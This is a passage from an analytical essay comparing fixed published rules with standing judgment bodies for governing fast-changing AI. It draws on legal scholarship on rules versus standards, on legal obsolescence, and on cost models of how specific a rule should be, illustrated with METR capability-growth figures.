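# Fixed Rules or Standing Judgment Bodies for Governing Fast-Changing AI

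## What rules, standards and judgment bodies are

Companies that build artificial intelligence govern it in two main ways, and many use both. They publish written requirements in advance, such as lists of forbidden uses and commitments about what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. They also appoint groups, from ethics councils to board committees, to judge particular cases as they come up. The balance between the two matters more as the technology changes faster, because people can only write requirements for the systems they know about, while a committee can examine a new system when it appears. But committees depend on what the company shows them, and the company can often dissolve them.

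Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice, which they call the choice between rules and standards.

### The test of timing

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A driver knows before setting out what the speed limit requires, but under the ban a court decides afterwards whether 50 on a wet road at dusk was too fast.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow defined rules and standards only by this difference in timing, that is, by whether a legal command gets its content before or after people act. His later survey, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), illustrates the test with water pollution. Under a rule, lawmakers list the substances that nobody may release, while under a standard they forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and a court decides after a release which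 substances count.

Rules and standards differ in degree. A partial list, a statement of the criteria a court will use, or common knowledge about what the court will do makes a standard more like a rule. Kaplow argues that if everybody expects the court to follow a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, the situation is almost the same as if lawmakers had written the study's results into the law. When a court sets a precedent for how it will treat a type of case, it also turns part of a standard into a rule.

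Rules fixed in advance can still change. Legislators and agencies often revise tax codes and environmental regulations, and Kaplow doubts that these heavily rule-governed fields change more slowly than the courts' open-ended negligence law. A company can likewise rewrite its policy every month and still govern by rules, as long as customers can read the current version before they act.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from whether something is a rule or a standard, though people often assume that rules are crude and standards subtle. A rule can be simple, like one speed limit for every road, or detailed, like a schedule of limits that varies with the road, the vehicle and the weather. A court applying an "excessive speed" standard could in theory weigh everything about the drive, but a busy court will probably look at only two or three facts. Kaplow's own example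 is tax codes, which go into far more detail than a jury would if simply asked what a person ought to pay. An AI company that replaces a long policy with a committee therefore gets finer judgment only if the committee spends substantial time on each case.

The distinction between rules and standards is also separate from the one between documents and institutions. A review team that checks customers' requests against a published list of banned uses is a body applying rules, and it has little left to decide. Standards often appear in documents, but a clause against "harmful" or "deceptive" use has little effect until somebody, even a single employee reviewing flagged accounts, decides what the word covers in a given case. A company therefore has to choose both how much to settle beforehand and who settles the rest.

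The timing test does not fit some AI decisions well. A court judges a driver after the drive, but a committee that reviews a model before release judges it before the release can do any harm. Kaplow notes that the line between before and after may stop mattering for licences, injunctions and other decisions about future conduct, since a definite answer comes before the conduct either way. The remaining choice is between deciding a whole class of cases with one statement and deciding one case at a time. On that reading, review before release belongs with standards, because the developer starts training a model without knowing exactly what the committee will demand.

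In AI policy, "standard" can also mean a technical specification from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation* (about 2020) uses the word in this sense. Most such specifications are rules by Kaplow's test.

### The documents and the bodies

An acceptable-use policy, also called a usage policy, is a company's published list of what customers may and may not do with its AI. Customers agree to it as a condition of service, and the company enforces it by restricting or closing accounts. Kaplow wrote mainly about public law, but the survey points out that the benefits of more detailed rules also arise in contracts and in the internal organisation of firms, where company policies belong.

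In a frontier safety framework, a developer publishes commitments on what it will do as its models reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. These frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a stated safeguard or a halt. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many frontier developers have committed to basing their safeguards on measured capabilities. A threshold looks like a speed limit, but applying it can require judgment, as a ban on "excessive speed" does. If the threshold is "meaningful help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon", somebody at the company has to decide whether the test results show "meaningful" help.

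A standing judgment body is a lasting group, inside or outside a company, charged with judging particular cases or decisions. Because it exists before a case arrives and remains afterwards, it can build up precedent, which a panel convened for one crisis cannot. The main kinds differ in what happens once they have reached a view:

- An advisory council, usually of outsiders, makes recommendations that the company may ignore.
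- An internal review committee consists of employees who approve, amend or refuse particular launches, research projects or customers. Senior executives can normally overrule it.
- A board committee with a veto consists of directors, who can stop a decision that management wants to take.
- An outside adjudicator decides cases whose outcome the company has agreed in advance to accept, as Meta has with its Oversight Board for individual decisions about content.

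Outside assessors establish facts that a judgment body may need, but leave the decision to others. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

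### The problem of pace

The "pacing problem" is legal scholars' name for the worry that technology changes faster than institutions can make law. In Brookings' version of the usual argument, AI was changing by the month, while an American agency often needed more than a year to turn a proposed rule into a final one. Brookings therefore favoured "soft law" for many uses of AI, meaning codes, guidelines and private standards that governments do not directly enforce and that their authors can update faster. Acceptable-use policies and safety frameworks began as soft law, but even they may not keep up with AI.

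The most widely cited measure of the pace of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in March 2025. They timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes much sooner. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled every six or seven months over the long run. The pace has since risen, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November.

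If task length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between a body's quarterly meetings, and by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about 10, between yearly revisions of a policy.

| Time between meetings or revisions | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if length doubles every 7 months |
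|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 100 times | 11 times |

Because the growth compounds, halving the interval between revisions reduces the growth to its square root, so half-yearly revision faces a factor of about 3 where annual revision faces 10. These factors are not very sensitive to error in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error of that size in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the annual factor somewhere between 8 and 13.

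The table does not show that a policy becomes ten times more outdated in a year. The measure covers mainly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a policy on coding agents and a policy on household robots may age at very different speeds. Equal multiples of the horizon also do not represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. METR adds that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that a company can hand over to AI, partly because the remaining failures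 tend to be more complicated and take more human labour to fix.

Time horizons for individual models are also far less certain than the trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have been unsteady, which makes it hard to write policies for future models. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the software forecasts much too conservative, because METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were reporting up to 27 hours for public models. That is close to the January forecast, but they used new and harder tasks, so the figures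 are only loosely comparable. A policy drafter who set a threshold in January would have had good reason to change it in March, and might have regretted the change by November.

How fast a rule decays depends on the assumptions behind it, so even a perfect measure of AI ability would not be enough to predict it. A ban on generating sexual images of children does not depend on the length of tasks AI can complete, and it will be as sound after that length doubles ten more times as it is now. But a security rule written on the assumption that no AI agent can work unattended overnight fails as soon as one can.

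### Four ways a rule goes out of date

Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 legal works published between 1930 and 2024 and compared the rules they described as obsolete. Under the resulting definition, a rule is obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and so made it less likely to have mostly desirable effects. For example, New York's requirement that drivers keep a hand on the wheel rested on the assumption that a car is out of control when no hand is on the wheel, and self-driving cars put that in doubt. Obsolescence differs from a gap in the law, which is a matter lawmakers never addressed. An acceptable-use policy with no clause on AI agents that spend money has a gap.

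Salvador sorts the cases into four forms, which can overlap.

The first is lost efficacy, which happens when people stop obeying the rule or the authorities can no longer enforce it. This happened to copyright law when the internet made copying easy and policing hard. A similar case in AI would be a company rule that an employee must approve every command an AI agent runs. Staff can follow the rule when the agent runs a dozen commands in an afternoon, but when it runs thousands, they start approving commands without reading them.

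A rule can also lose effectiveness, when people obey it but it no longer achieves its purpose. American wiretapping law protected messages in transit, so when the Secret Service seized a computer and read the e-mails stored on it, a court found that it had not violated that law. Capability thresholds can fail in the same way when the test behind them stops giving reliable measurements. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of running results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. A developer that had promised new safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours could have run the test faithfully and still not known whether its model had reached that threshold.

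A rule can also outlive its purpose. An 1872 California law treated a husband living with his wife as the father of her children unless he was impotent, presumably to spare families speculation that nobody could then resolve. Paternity tests have since removed that reason for the rule. OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. A standing rule against releasing any model that writes as well as GPT-2 would serve no purpose now that anyone can download a far better one.

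Finally, a rule can become harmful when circumstances change. Landowners once owned the air above their land "up to the heavens", which harmed nobody until aeroplanes arrived. American courts then set the doctrine aside. A flat ban on using a model to write code that exploits software flaws could become harmful in the same way. While models are poor at writing such code, the ban is a precaution with little downside. Once attackers can get capable models elsewhere, it mostly hampers security teams who need working exploits to test their own systems.

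Each form needs a different fix. Broader drafting might have saved the wiretapping law, as Salvador points out, but it would have done little for copyright, where the problem was enforcement. Falling compliance shows up in data, but deciding that a rule has lost its purpose or become harmful requires agreement on what it was for. Salvador offers no indicators for measuring any of this, so there is no sound way yet to use a doubling time to estimate how long a policy will last.

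Salvador counts judge-made doctrines among the rules that can become obsolete, and the landowners' claim to the air was one such doctrine. A standing body's precedents can therefore become obsolete too. For example, a committee that decided in 2024 what counts as adequate human supervision of an AI agent made a rule for later cases with the agents of 2024 in mind.

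## How the pace of change affects the choice: a cost model

A written policy and a committee's precedents can both go out of date, so a company can't choose between them on that basis alone. A rule that will be useless in three months may still be worth writing if it saves enough trouble in the meantime. In a 1992 article, Kaplow tried to work out when rules save more than they cost, and later economists added the rate of change to the calculation.

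### Costs at three stages

Kaplow counts costs at three stages: when somebody writes a law, when people decide how to act under it, and when somebody enforces it.

Specific rules take more work to write than a general standard. A company can write "do not use this model to cause harm" in a minute. To ban particular uses of the model, it has to find out which ones do harm, debate the borderline cases, and find wording that covers the harmful uses without also banning similar harmless ones.

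From then on, the standard costs more. A customer who reads it has to guess what the company will count as harm, and may pay a lawyer for a better guess. In a dispute, a reviewer has to work out what a rule's author would have settled beforehand. Under a rule, both can look up the answer. Kaplow adds that because it costs less to find out what a rule requires, more people will do so and act on it. A carefully tailored standard does little good if people cannot afford to learn what it means for them.

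A company writes a rule once, but without one, customers have to guess and reviewers have to judge case by case, so a lot depends on the number of cases. If ten thousand customers a month want to know whether they may use a model to screen job applicants, one careful answer in the policy spares ten thousand guesses. If a single customer wants to use it to plan a submarine's route, the company does better to answer when asked. The cases also have to be alike, because ten thousand requests that each raise a different question are no easier to write a rule for than one rare request. The count should include every customer who wonders whether a use is allowed, as well as the few whose accounts a reviewer opens, because a rule helps them all, just as a speed limit helps millions of drivers who never go to court.

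Kaplow argues that how easily law can be revised is itself a design choice. Standards are usually considered easier to keep current, because a court that decides today what was "reasonable" can use today's facts, while a rule stays as it is until somebody amends it. But the people who set up a legal system can put a rule in a constitution or leave it to an agency that may change it at will, and they can also let courts bind themselves to old precedents. When a rule lags behind events, the cause may be the amendment procedure more than the decision to have a rule. An AI company designs its own procedure, and can let one policy manager edit the list of banned uses or require a board vote.

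### A model of how detailed to be

Kaplow's argument leaves open how much a faster pace of change should shift the balance. Fon and Parisi's 2004 working paper, *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, treats this as a problem of choosing the best level of detail for a law, on a scale from standards (least specific) to rules (most specific). The scale fits Kaplow's timing test only roughly, but when a law is specific in their sense, lawmakers have settled a great deal in advance.

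The lawmaker chooses the specificity *s* that gives the largest value of

N·V(s, ω) − F(s, λ, κ) − N·C(s, σ, κ)

which is the total value of the law, minus the cost of writing it, minus the cost of applying it.

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Equivalent in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| s | How specific the law is | How much the usage policy settles in advance |
| N | How often the law applies | The number of cases under the policy |
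| V | Average value of the law per case | The good the policy does in each case |
| ω | Expected rate of obsolescence | How fast new models undermine the policy's assumptions |
| F | Fixed cost of writing the law | Research, drafting and approval |
| λ | Difficulty of legislating, including the work of fitting new law to old | The number of sign-offs and related documents |
| κ | Complexity of the regulated activity | The variety of products and uses |
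| C | Cost of judging one case | Reviewers' time per case |
| σ | Specialisation of the courts | Reviewers' expertise |

Fon and Parisi assume that extra detail makes a law more valuable and cheaper to apply, though each addition helps less than the one before. Detail also makes a law more expensive to write, and each addition costs more than the last. They also assume that the faster a law becomes obsolete, the less it is worth and the less extra detail adds to its value. Their result about the pace of change depends on this last assumption, which seems reasonable because a law that mentions more facts contains more that can become outdated.

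The author should keep adding detail until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. Write V_s for the change in V that comes from slightly more detail, and C_s and F_s for the matching changes in C and F. The best specificity then satisfies

N·(V_s − C_s) = F_s

C_s is negative because detail lowers the cost of judging each case, so subtracting C_s adds to the gain. The left side is therefore the gain from extra detail over all N cases, and the right side is the cost of writing that detail.

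Suppose N rises and nothing else changes. The left side grows while the right side stays put, so the author should add detail until diminishing gains and rising drafting costs bring the two back into line. If ω rises instead, V_s falls and the left side shrinks, so the author should cut detail. Differentiating the condition gives the same two results in symbols:

ds/dN = (V_s − C_s)/D, which is positive

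ds/dω = N·V_sω/D, which is negative

Here V_sω is the effect of faster obsolescence on the gain from detail, and Fon and Parisi assume this effect is negative. D is F_ss + N·C_ss − N·V_ss, where the double subscripts denote how fast each marginal effect changes. Their assumptions make D positive.

AI increases both the number of cases and the speed at which rules become obsolete. More than a billion people use it, and the systems they use change every few months. Fon and Parisi associate this combination with booming areas of law and find that the best level of detail could rise or fall. Under their condition, it rises if the number of cases grows by a larger factor than the gain per case shrinks. If cases double while faster obsolescence takes away a third of the gain per case, the total gain from extra detail becomes 2 × 2/3, or 4/3 of what it was, and the policy should become more specific.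 If obsolescence takes away two-thirds of the gain per case, the total falls to 2/3 of what it was and the policy should become vaguer.

The best choice will probably differ between clauses of the same policy. The ban on sexual images of children applies to an enormous number of requests and hardly goes out of date, so it is worth writing in careful detail. Limits on unsupervised AI agents also cover many cases, but they go out of date quickly. N counts only the cases that a clause could settle, so a billion users do not by themselves make N large.

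Fon and Parisi find that the best specificity rises with σ, the court's degree of specialisation, so more specialised courts should apply more detailed law. By the same reasoning, a company with a committee of specialists should write more detailed policies. But the result follows from their assumption that detail saves more work in a specialist court than in a general one. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because an expert can often apply a vague word quickly. In discussing complexity, Fon and Parisi say that a more complex activity makes detail both harder to write and more useful to the judge, so it can raise or lower the best specificity. They also remark that better-trained judges would justify less specific law, which leans towards the opposite assumption.

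To test whether lawmakers behave as the model predicts, Fon and Parisi counted the provisions in several civil codes. The French code of 1804 has 387 provisions on contracts and sales but only 5 on torts, the law of wrongful injury. They argue that the industrial revolution had made older, more specific tort rules obsolete, so the drafters kept to broad principles. The German code of 1900 has 30 provisions on torts, and a draft European code of 2004 has 62. The French code was also written soon after the end of feudalism had unsettled land ownership, and it has 194 provisions on property, compared with 442 in the German code.

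This is weak support because a count of articles ignores their length, and the explanations came after the counts. The explanations also differ by subject. Fon and Parisi attribute the shorter contract law of Germany and Italy to the need to unify diverse regions, which has little to do with the pace of change. They say that agency law, which covers people acting on another's behalf, became more detailed as commerce stabilized. Yet the Israeli draft code of 2004 has 14 provisions on agency, fewer than any of the older codes they counted. Fon and Parisi call the evidence anecdotal and urge caution in using it to set policy.

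### What cheap revision changes

The difficulty of legislating, λ, differs greatly between governments and companies. In the model, a higher λ makes each added detail harder to write, so the best rule is less specific. Fon and Parisi were thinking of civil codes in which a change to one article disturbs many others.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that American agencies have a similar problem. Federal rulemaking now involves so much procedure and legal risk that agencies avoid it, and their existing rules go out of date. Lawyers call this "ossification". Agencies rely instead on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which Dickinson considers less transparent and less accountable. Dickinson would leave most AI problems to general law on fraud, injury and contract, which courts develop case by case. In Fon and Parisi's terms, a high λ and a high ω both favour that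 approach, but a large number of similar cases counts against it.

A company can make λ very low. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, published in October 2025, describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, a model trained to judge cases by reasoning from a written safety policy. Companies more often use a classifier, which learns from examples to sort content into allowed and forbidden and has to be retrained when the policy changes. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can update policies in live products faster than it could retrain a classifier, but each case takes more computing and more time. In the cost model, λ is lower and C is higher, which makes most sense for policies that change often.

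Such tools reduce the work of putting new wording into effect. Staff still have to discover that the old wording has failed and agree on a replacement, which may be most of the work when a policy is contested.

Fon and Parisi also assume that the lawmaker writes the law only once, so their formula leaves out a second benefit of cheap revision: a company can replace an outdated rule before it does much damage.

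### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to govern some use of its model by a rule or by a standard. The numbers here are invented, and the hours include work by both the company and its customers. The rule takes 300 hours more to write than the standard and saves 1 hour in every case, so it has to cover 300 cases to make up for the extra writing time. That takes six months at 50 cases a month and about 18 days at 500.

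Even a short-lived rule is worth writing if there are enough cases. If the rule lasts 12 months, it saves a net 300 hours compared with the standard at 50 cases a month (600 saved, less 300) and 5,700 at 500 cases a month. If the rule lasts only 3 months and the company then goes back to the standard, the company loses 150 hours at 50 cases a month but still saves 1,200 at 500.

Now suppose the rule goes out of date after 3 months but the company keeps enforcing it. Customers cannot do legitimate work, they appeal, and staff have to correct the mistakes, so every case takes 2 hours more than it would under the standard. The company could instead spend another 300 hours rewriting the rule each time it goes out of date, which would be three times in the year.

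| Policy over one year | Hours gained or lost against the standard, 50 cases a month | The same, 500 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Rule stays sound for 12 months | +300 | +5,700 |
| Rule goes stale after 3 months; company returns to the standard | −150 | +1,200 |
| Rule goes stale after 3 months; company leaves it in force | −1,050 | −7,800 |
| Company rewrites the rule every 3 months | −600 | +4,800 |

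At 500 cases a month, then, the company should write the rule and keep updating it. Failing to update it also costs the most at that volume, because the outdated rule is applied to 500 cases a month. At 50 cases a month, updating the rule costs less than leaving it unchanged, but never writing it would have cost even less.

Cutting each rewrite from 300 hours to 30 reverses the result for the smaller caseload of 50 cases a month, where the rule then takes 210 fewer hours over the year than the standard. The two take equal time at 100 hours per rewrite.

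Delay in replacing an outdated rule can matter more than the time spent drafting. At 500 cases a month, each version of the rule saves 1,200 hours over the three months before it goes out of date, after subtracting the time spent writing it. It then loses 1,000 hours for each month it stays in use. If staff take more than about five weeks to notice the problem and replace the rule, the standard would have been better. A company that can publish a new policy in an afternoon gains little from that speed if it looks for problems only once a year.

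The example favors the standard by assuming that judging a case takes the same amount of time before and after the technology changes. In practice, reviewers also have to learn about the new systems.

### Whether to wait

A lawmaker who expects change can also put off writing the rule. According to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) first showed that waiting for information has value when a decision cannot be undone. Economists have since treated a new law as a kind of investment. The lawmaker spends time and money now for uncertain benefits later, and cannot recover that time and money if the law proves a mistake.

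In the running example, suppose there is an even chance that a model due next month will make the rule obsolete. If the company writes the rule now, it gains a month of savings but has an even chance of wasting 300 hours, which is an expected waste of 150 hours. It should therefore write the rule now if it has more than 150 cases a month and wait if it has fewer.

Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list the conditions that favour delay in a model by Parisi and co-authors. Lawmakers gain more from waiting when they cannot recover the cost of making the law, when the situation is becoming more certain, when the law's value is growing over time, and when its early benefits are small. Some AI policies meet the first condition, since lawmakers cannot recover the months spent negotiating a threshold. The condition about certainty is much harder to meet. Cotra's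 forecast of AI capabilities for 2026 looked too low after seven weeks, so a drafter who had waited those weeks for a clearer view would have ended up less certain.

*The Virtues of Hesitation* (Khan and Stinchcombe, 2015) studies decisions in which circumstances keep changing and every response is costly. In its model, the best response depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that the next change comes in the next moment, given that it has not come yet. It also depends on whether the decision-maker is adapting to a change that has already happened or guarding against one that has not.

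Waiting to adapt to a change helps only if further change is becoming less likely. In that case, the longer a new situation has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last, so waiting helps separate lasting changes from passing ones. Khan and Stinchcombe's examples come from the American constitution. Seventy-two years passed between the Seneca Falls Convention on women's rights and the amendment that gave women the vote, and that change lasted. Prohibition also followed a long campaign, but the country repealed it after 14 years. If further change is becoming more likely, the best plan is either to adapt at once or to leave things alone. METR's doubling time measures steady growth rather than separate jumps, so it is only a rough guide to the likelihood of further jumps in AI. Still, its recent fall does not suggest that change is becoming rarer. For an AI company, this favors rewriting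 promptly where a detailed rule is worthwhile and using a standard where it is not.

Precautions against a danger follow a different pattern. Putting one off saves the interest on its cost, but the danger may arrive first. If the precaution costs C, the interest rate is r, and having the precaution in place when the danger arrives would bring a net benefit of B, one should wait only while the hazard rate is below

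r·C/B

and rising towards it. Take a safeguard that costs 300, an interest rate of 1 per cent a month, and a net benefit of 3,000. Waiting saves 3 a month, so it makes sense only while the monthly chance of the danger is below 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. When a safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is large, hardly any delay is worth it. The formula does assume that the safeguard would be the same whenever the company adopted it. If a few months of research would make it much better, there is more reason to wait.

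Khan and Stinchcombe see a similar split in American government, where Congress deliberates slowly and the president can act fast in an emergency.

Fagan and Khan add that delaying a law has a drawback, because people prepare more for laws they expect soon. If a government announces that it will soon build a sea wall, residents may repair the houses behind it, and the wall then protects more. If the wall is decades away, they do not make the repairs. In their model, the best date for the law is therefore earlier than it would be if people prepared the same amount whenever the law was due. Customers of an AI company might similarly build monitoring into their products if they knew the company would soon require it, and leave it out if the requirement were only under discussion.

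Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, uses the case for delay to argue against new AI bills in the United States. Legislators who wait can still act later, when they know which problems are real. Rinehart points out that waiting would not leave AI ungoverned, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents are already relevant to it, and consumer protection and product recall powers also apply. The argument depends on that fallback. A company that delays a detailed rule gives up little if a broad clause and a competent reviewer cover the same ground, but without them it permits the use until it decides. Rinehart is less convincing on extreme risks, where the post puts detection ahead of prevention. If the harm is irreversible, detection may come too late to help, and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning about irreversible decisions then supports acting early.

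*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2009) found that in fast-innovating fields, the less precise a law is, the less time lawmakers should wait before enacting it. Waiting for more information is less useful when a requirement is broad, because a broad requirement commits its author to less. A company could therefore issue a broad clause on the day it launches a new product and add the detailed list after seeing how customers use the product.

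### Authors and judges with interests of their own

In all these models, the lawmaker wants what is best for everyone. Fagan and Khan say their key assumption is that lawmakers and citizens share a goal, and Fon and Parisi's lawmaker maximises the law's total value minus its total cost. An AI company writing its own policy pays for the drafting and reviewing, while its customers do most of the guessing and strangers suffer much of the harm from misuse. If the company counts only its own costs and benefits, it will probably settle less in advance than it should under the formula. It may also prefer a vague clause because that leaves it free to keep a valuable customer.

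How quickly rules become obsolete also starts to depend on managers' interests, because somebody in the company has to declare a rule out of date. A manager whose product launch is blocked by a rule will find evidence that it is outdated sooner than one whose product it protects.

The same difficulty arises with judges, because C measures the cost of reaching a decision, not whether the decision is right. A reviewer who fears for their job might approve every profitable request in minutes, and this would appear in the formula as a saving. Dickinson prefers to rely on courts for a related reason, arguing that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the government rules meant to constrain them. But a committee that a company appoints and can dissolve lacks a court's independence.

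Self-interest also affects whether lower revision costs are beneficial. In Fon and Parisi's model, a lower λ can only help, because it reduces the cost of writing the same law. But when a company writes a rule and also bears the cost of obeying it, a lower λ makes it easier for the company to delete a sound rule as soon as it gets in the way.

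## The case for fixed, published rules

Much of the argument for fixed rules starts from the danger that people who decide case by case can decide in their own favour. Defenders of rules accept that a rule will sometimes produce a bad result, but they argue that over many cases, real people using their own judgment will often do worse.

### Tying the hands of whoever decides

Scalia (1989), then a US Supreme Court justice, made this argument about judges in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*. As a law student, Scalia had admired courts that decide only the case in front of them. Such a court might hold that nine facts together entitle somebody to compensation, and leave open whether eight would have been enough. Scalia came to think that this seemingly modest approach leaves judges freer than general rules do. A judge who has announced a general rule has to follow it in the next case, even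 if the result is unwelcome, but one who has found only that the law was broken "on balance" can find next time that, on balance, it was not. Lawyers and academics can hardly ever prove that two such decisions conflict, which weakens their criticism, the one effective check on arbitrary judges.

A committee at an AI company has the same freedom. If it approves one customer's surveillance product and refuses another's, it can always find some difference between them to justify the decision. A published ban on identifying people from live camera footage would leave it much less discretion.

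Scalia thought rules also give judges courage. A judge can more easily free a widely hated defendant when earlier cases plainly require it than when the only ground is that the trial was, all things considered, unfair. Similarly, a safety researcher who has to tell the chief executive that a launch cannot go ahead could point to a commitment the company has already published, which is a stronger position than a personal judgment that the launch is too risky.

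Even Scalia did not want rules for everything. Like Aristotle, he left matters to personal judgment when nobody could write an exact rule for them. Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, reply that the US Constitution relies on standards in many places, including its grant of executive power. Much of the disagreement over AI is about how many of its problems are impossible to write exact rules for.

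In *Playing by the Rules*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) defended rules for a different reason, as a way of allocating power among decision-makers. An article from the same year, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991), illustrates the point with a police officer. American law forbids officers to bug a suspect without a court order, except in a short list of emergencies. An officer might have good grounds for thinking that, in one particular case, an unauthorised bug would stop a dangerous criminal and harm nobody. Even if the officer were right, Schauer would still deny them the power to add an exception, because that power belongs to somebody else. Likewise, a product manager who thinks a safety rule makes no sense for the next launch has reason to ask the rule's owner to change it but is not entitled to ignore it.

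### Rules that catch the wrong cases

Most rules cover some cases they should not and miss some they should cover. Lawyers call these faults over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness. A minimum driving age of 16 stops some responsible 15-year-olds from driving but allows some reckless adults to drive. Schauer gives the example of a restaurant's "no dogs" rule, which excludes a well-behaved guide dog but does not cover bears.

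One answer is to write a better rule, since rules can be as detailed as their drafters like, as Kaplow pointed out. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a law that grants custody of children to the mother unless she is addicted to drugs. It is still a rule, because both parents can work out the outcome beforehand. A rule becomes more like a standard when judges keep adding exceptions that nobody could have foreseen. A company can therefore exempt verified vaccine researchers from its ban on questions about dangerous viruses and still have a rule, but not if its reviewers also exempt anyone who seems trustworthy.

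However detailed a rule is, it will fit some cases badly, so Schauer also compares the rule's errors with those officials would make if they could depart from it. Suppose that following a rule produces six mistakes in a thousand cases, while letting officials depart from it whenever they see fit produces ten. One of the six mistakes is then not enough reason to give officials that freedom, because they would make more mistakes overall. But the severity of the mistakes also matters. If each of the rule's six did twice as much damage as each of the officials' ten, the totals would be 12 and 10, and the rule would do more harm. Schauer does not assume that rules always do better, and rejects Scalia's hostility to judges who make law. Which approach is better depends on who the officials are and what kinds of mistakes they tend to make.

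An engineer may be right to think that breaking a rule would be best today, while the company is right to forbid it because it expects engineers who think so to be wrong more often than not. Schauer doubts that most societies would be willing to punish people whose disobedience turned out well. The suggested alternative is to punish only the breaches that turn out badly, but very heavily. That would work poorly for the gravest AI risks, because most reckless releases will probably turn out fine by luck and go unpunished, and no penalty would be large enough after a catastrophe.

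### Deciding before the emergency

Economists who recommend waiting before making a rule stress that information improves with time. *Against Flexibility* (Super, 2011) answers that other things a decision needs become scarcer, especially the time and attention of people able to make it. A late decision may also be worth less than an early one. After Hurricane Katrina hit the American Gulf Coast in 2005, relief programmes built around flexibility failed badly because their decisions came late and were often defective, while programmes with detailed templates prepared in advance helped quickly and effectively.

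Suppose an AI company learns that its newest model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Its best people will be busy finding out exactly what the model can do and who has been using it. If they also have to decide who can cut off customers and whether hospitals should keep their access, they will probably decide badly.

The comparison with hurricanes is imperfect. People need much the same things after each hurricane, so officials know what to prepare, but an AI company may be preparing for something nobody has seen. Still, Super argues that when a decision has to wait, parts of it can often be made in advance. A company that cannot yet choose which test result should trigger a shutdown can still decide who has the authority to order one and how quickly customers must lose access.

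### Why a good promise becomes inconvenient

These arguments depend on people being biased, mistaken or overworked. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that discretion can fail even without these problems. In the paper's model, the government knows what its actions will do, shares society's goals, and considers the whole future.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. The figures here are invented. Living on the plain is worth $50 million more to a group of families than living elsewhere. Floods would do $100 million of damage to their houses, and dams to stop the floods would cost taxpayers $80 million.

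1. Before anyone builds, the government announces that it will never build dams there.
2. If the families believed this, they would stay away, because they would gain $50 million and lose $100 million.
3. But the families can work out what the government will want to do once the houses exist. It will then have to choose between $100 million of damage and $80 million of dams, and the dams are cheaper.
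4. The families therefore build, and the government protects them. Society spends $80 million for a benefit of $50 million, so it ends up $30 million worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

Once the houses were there, the government made the best choice available and still got a bad result. This is time inconsistency, in which the best plan made today is no longer the planner's best choice when the time comes to act. A ban on building houses would have solved the problem, as would an irreversible commitment not to build dams.

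The general argument needs only a little algebra. Let A be the effect of slightly more flood protection on society's welfare, given the houses that people have already built. Let B be the effect of expecting that protection on how many houses they build in the first place, and C the effect of each extra house on welfare. A government that decides late can no longer influence the building, so it adds protection until

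A = 0

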